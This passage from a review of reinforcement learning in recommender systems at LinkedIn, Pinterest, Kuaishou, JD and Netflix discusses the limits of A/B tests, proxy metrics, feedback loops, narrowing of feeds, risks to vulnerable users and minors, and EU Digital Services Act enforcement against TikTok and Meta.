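The gains cannot simply be added up, because each successful change became part of the system that supplied the data for the next test. The results are good evidence that the top-K correction and the cap increased watch time, but weaker evidence about satisfaction. Chen and colleagues interpret the rise in videos viewed as a sign that users enjoyed themselves more, but the top-K correction slightly reduced the number of videos viewed, which by the same standard would mean less enjoyment.

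### Systems from 2025 and 2026

#### LinkedIn: notifications

*Generative Sequential Notification Optimization via Multi-Objective Decision Transformers* (Ocejo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes how LinkedIn uses offline reinforcement learning to decide whether to send a notification as a push alert, show it as a badge on the app's icon or hold it back. The team ran an existing policy, trained with conservative Q-learning, on 2% of users for a week and had it make some choices at random. They then trained a decision transformer on those records to predict each action from the user's history and the reward that followed. In use, the transformer first predicts a range of likely future rewards, then picks the action that usually goes with a chosen point in that range.

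The new policy produced 0.72% more sessions than the conservative one. The comparison is valuable because both policies came from offline reinforcement learning. Sessions prompted by notifications are a doubtful sign of benefit, though the reward penalizes sending too many.

#### Pinterest: a simulator built from logs

In *RecoMind* (Ben Ayed, Singh and colleagues, 2025), Pinterest researchers turned an existing model of user responses, trained on 700 million video sessions, into a simulator. They used it to train a Q-learning program, with the predicted probability that the user would save each video as the reward. The discount factor, γ, was 0.75, which gave the program a planning horizon of about four videos.

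In a live test on 40 million users, people watched 15.8% more videos for at least ten seconds and saved 3.7% more. These gains are large, but they are relative to a policy that ranked videos only by the predicted chance of a save. A production ranker that combines several signals might have been harder to beat. The simulation had predicted that people would hide 2.5% fewer videos, but the live results don't include that measure. They also cover only what people did within a session, so they don't show whether people came back more often.

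#### Kuaishou: generative recommendation

OneRec is a generative recommender, which produces a short code for the next video piece by piece, as a language model produces a sentence. It is first trained to imitate past recommendations. In the reinforcement learning stage, it generates codes for many videos a user might be shown, and a separate reward model, trained on logged clicks, likes and watching, scores them. Training then makes the higher-scoring videos more likely to be recommended. Matveev and colleagues argue that such systems learn to recommend what the reward model scores highly instead of optimising long-term reward.

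The *OneRec Technical Report* contains evidence for that concern. One change to the training raised the predicted viewing score by 5.6% but time in the app by only 0.04%. The developers attribute this to slight *reward hacking*, which means raising the reward without achieving the goal it is meant to measure. In a one-week test on 5% of users, OneRec alone roughly matched the old system on time spent, but in the main app likes fell by 2.0% and follows by 2.9%. When the developers also used the reward model to select among OneRec's suggestions, time in the main app rose by 0.54% and a seven-day retention measure by 0.05%.

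The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes replacing the reward model's scores with users' own responses. A video counts as a success if its watch time ranks high among the user's watch times for videos of similar length. A "dislike" counts as a failure, and training ignores everything else. Time in the main app was 0.47% higher than with the first version, and the retention measure was 0.07% higher. The developers acknowledge that they use a fixed rule to link short-term responses to long-term value instead of optimising long-term value directly.

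#### Shopping and streaming

*GenRec* (2026), from the Chinese retailer JD, helps separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of a new generative model. The model alone raised clicks by 8.5% and transactions by 7.3%, and adding reinforcement learning increased those gains to 9.5% and 8.7%. Most of the improvement therefore came from the model, so reporting only the final figures could easily give reinforcement learning too much credit.

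Reinforcement learning doesn't always improve a recommender system. *Adaptive Loss Balancing for Noise-Robust GRPO in Generative Recommendation* (2026) reports a production test in which a standard version of reinforcement learning had no significant effect on any of three measures. In a second test, a version that trained only on cases where the reward seemed reliable raised them by 0.27% to 0.43%. The two tests ran in different weeks against different controls, so comparing them does not show how much the restriction helped.

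In *GenRec* (2026), Netflix describes a separate system, also called GenRec, whose training gives more weight to recorded choices that reward models associate with long-term satisfaction. The team found this simpler method easier to deploy and maintain than full reinforcement learning.

### What a short test misses

#### Slow changes in habits

A new policy can increase use in its first week but reduce it over a year. Suppose it makes people spend 1% more time in an app but raises the share who quit each month from 5.0% to 5.2%. After a year, 2.5% fewer of the original users remain than under the old policy, and together they spend 1.5% less time in the app. A one-week test would mainly show the gain. The Kuaishou test by Cai and colleagues needed about 100 days.

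#### Stand-in measures

*Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (2026) describes satisfaction as observable only through sparse, noisy signals over days or weeks. Teams therefore use stand-ins. Netflix sensibly learns its stand-ins from historical data, but past associations may not hold once a policy starts to maximise a stand-in. For example, people who finish a series may stay subscribed longer because they like the service, and pushing everyone to finish a series would not make them like it.

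Neither clicks nor viewing time proves that users are satisfied. *MTRec* (2025) makes this point about clicks, but its live evidence is a rise of about 7% in viewing time. Total reward can also mislead. In *Beyond Temporal Proximity* (2026), one version of the recommender earned a higher total reward by keeping the interaction going to the 30-step limit, while the average reward per recommendation fell. Asking a random sample of users whether their time was well spent, and comparing the answers between groups, would help to detect policies that prolong use without making it more worthwhile.

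#### Creators and other users

Ordinary A/B tests assign viewers to groups, so they can hide large effects on creators. In a separate test where OneRec-V2 handled every request from 1% of users, views of *cold-start* videos (new videos with little history) fell by 44.7% in the main app and 36.7% in its lighter version. If those users are typical, a new creator's total views would have fallen by about 0.4% during the test, too little to notice, but would fall by about 37% to 45% after a full launch, and some creators might stop posting. In the main test, the new model handled only part of the test group's requests, and the headline results did not include views of new videos.

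Users in one test group also affect results in the other. Suppose a shop has 100 discounted coats that would sell out anyway, 50 to each group. If a new policy leads its group to buy 60, only 40 are left for the other group. The new policy appears 50% better, but the shop has sold no more coats. Assigning whole regions to each policy, or assigning creators and sellers as well as viewers, reduces such errors but leaves fewer independent units to compare.

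### How a system shapes its own training data

A recommender chooses what to show based on how users responded to what it showed before, so a chance difference in early clicks can persist. In a hypothetical example, two equally good videos are each shown 100 times and by chance get 12 and 8 clicks. The system then shows only the first video, 10,000 more times, and it gets another 1,000 clicks. A program that learns from total clicks would now compare 1,012 with 8. Click rates give a fairer comparison, 10% against 8%, but they still favor the first video, so the system can correct the mistake only if it deliberately varies what it shows.

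Chen and colleagues simulated an extreme version, with ten items worth 1 to 10 points and an old system that showed the worst items most often. Without importance weights, the new policy recommends each item in proportion to its old probability times its reward, so the best item rises only from 1.8% to 4.5% of recommendations, and the average reward from 4 to 5.5 points. With the weights, the policy learns to choose the best item every time. In the live test, the weights nearly tripled the share of proposals that came from outside the most frequently proposed videos.

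A normal A/B test barely tests this loop, because a policy serving a small share of users learns mostly from data collected by the old system. To test the value of random choices, Chen and colleagues split the data as well as the users. Both models learned from the data of the same 90% of users, plus the data of their own 5%.

A system can also improve by learning from its own recommendations. When OneRec-V2 learned only from videos that the traditional recommender had shown, comments in the main app fell by 5.0% and videos viewed by 0.9%, compared with the first OneRec. When its training data also included OneRec's recommendations, comments rose by 6.4% and videos viewed by 0.7%. The new data corrected some of its mistakes, but the range of videos it shows could still gradually narrow.

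### Whether recommendations become narrower

Kuaishou provides the strongest evidence of narrowing. Views of new videos fell, and cluster density, which presumably reflects how similar the recommended videos are, rose by 11.7% in the main app. Without filtering, the first OneRec also showed many more videos from "viral content farms", which mostly repost and clip other people's work. Lowering the reward for these videos once they passed a set share cut their exposure by 9.6%, with no loss of watch time.

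Other systems broadened what people saw. The improved version in *Adaptive Loss Balancing* increased the number of product categories that users saw and clicked. *Diverse-Teacher On-Policy Distillation for Generative Recommendation* (2026) describes a 15-day test at the wholesale marketplace 1688 in which a new generative recommender showed more products that are rarely seen, and users clicked on them more often. At Kwai Brazil, a cold-start measure improved by 2.1% after engineers added a component for new videos, with its own quota. Ben Ayed and colleagues report no change in diversity but give no figures.

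Together, the results suggest that the reward and the quotas matter more than whether a system uses reinforcement learning. They provide little evidence about any one person's feed. If each of 100 users sees videos only about their own hobby, the platform as a whole shows 100 subjects and looks diverse. Measuring the effect on individuals would require following the same people for months and comparing them with a holdout group.

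### Minors, vulnerable users and consent

An average can hide serious harm to a few people. Suppose one user in 1,000 is vulnerable to content about extreme dieting, and a policy raises their risk of harm from 1% to 2%. Across all users, the risk rises by 0.001 percentage points, which is too small to detect in a test with 4 million people in each group. A separate analysis of the 4,000 vulnerable users in each group would probably detect the increase, but the platform would first have to identify them by collecting or inferring sensitive information. Age is easier to use, and results for teenagers should be a separate guardrail.

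A platform cannot tell interest from distress using an engagement reward, because someone who watches one video after another about weight loss produces the same signal as someone enjoying football clips. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* describes this pattern as a "rabbit hole" and mentions sadness, isolation and body image as harmful subjects. A platform can use a hard rule outside the learned policy to limit how often such subjects repeat, as a hospital uses one to prevent dangerous doses.

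Platforms rarely ask users for consent before each A/B test. In 2012, Facebook changed the emotional tone of 689,003 people's feeds for a week to see whether this affected what they wrote. It relied on its general terms of use for consent, and the study caused a public outcry when it was published in 2014. Asking permission for every small ranking change would be impractical, but before a test that deliberately risks harm, a platform should get independent review and explicit consent, and it should exclude minors.

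### Duties under the EU Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act places its strictest duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

| Duty | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Every year, and before releasing a feature likely to have a critical effect on the risks, including those to minors and mental health |
| Mitigation | Reasonable measures against those risks, which can include testing and changing the recommender |
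| Audit | A yearly check by independent auditors, at the platform's expense |
| Researcher access | Data for approved researchers who study these risks |
| A feed without profiling | At least one such option for each recommender |

A major new recommendation policy may therefore need a risk assessment before release, and A/B results by age group would be useful evidence for that assessment. The feed without profiling cannot replace a control group, because the people who choose it differ from those who don't.

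The Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. During 2026 it turned to design and recommendation. *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in February the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's infinite scroll could put people into "autopilot mode". TikTok called the findings false and said it would challenge them.

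In July, the European Commission issued preliminary findings against Facebook and Instagram over features including personalised recommendation, autoplay, infinite scroll and notifications (MediaPost, *EU Commission*, 2026). The fine could reach $12 billion, according to Stanciuc's *EU* (2026).

The November finding against TikTok concerns the recommender most directly. The Commission preliminarily found that TikTok did not adequately assess or reduce the risk of rabbit holes. According to Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026), the Commission objects that the system treats repeated watching of potentially triggering videos as "positive signs of interest". TikTok disputes the finding, which does not decide the case. If the Commission confirms it, platforms will struggle to defend a policy whose only evidence of benefit is that people watched more.
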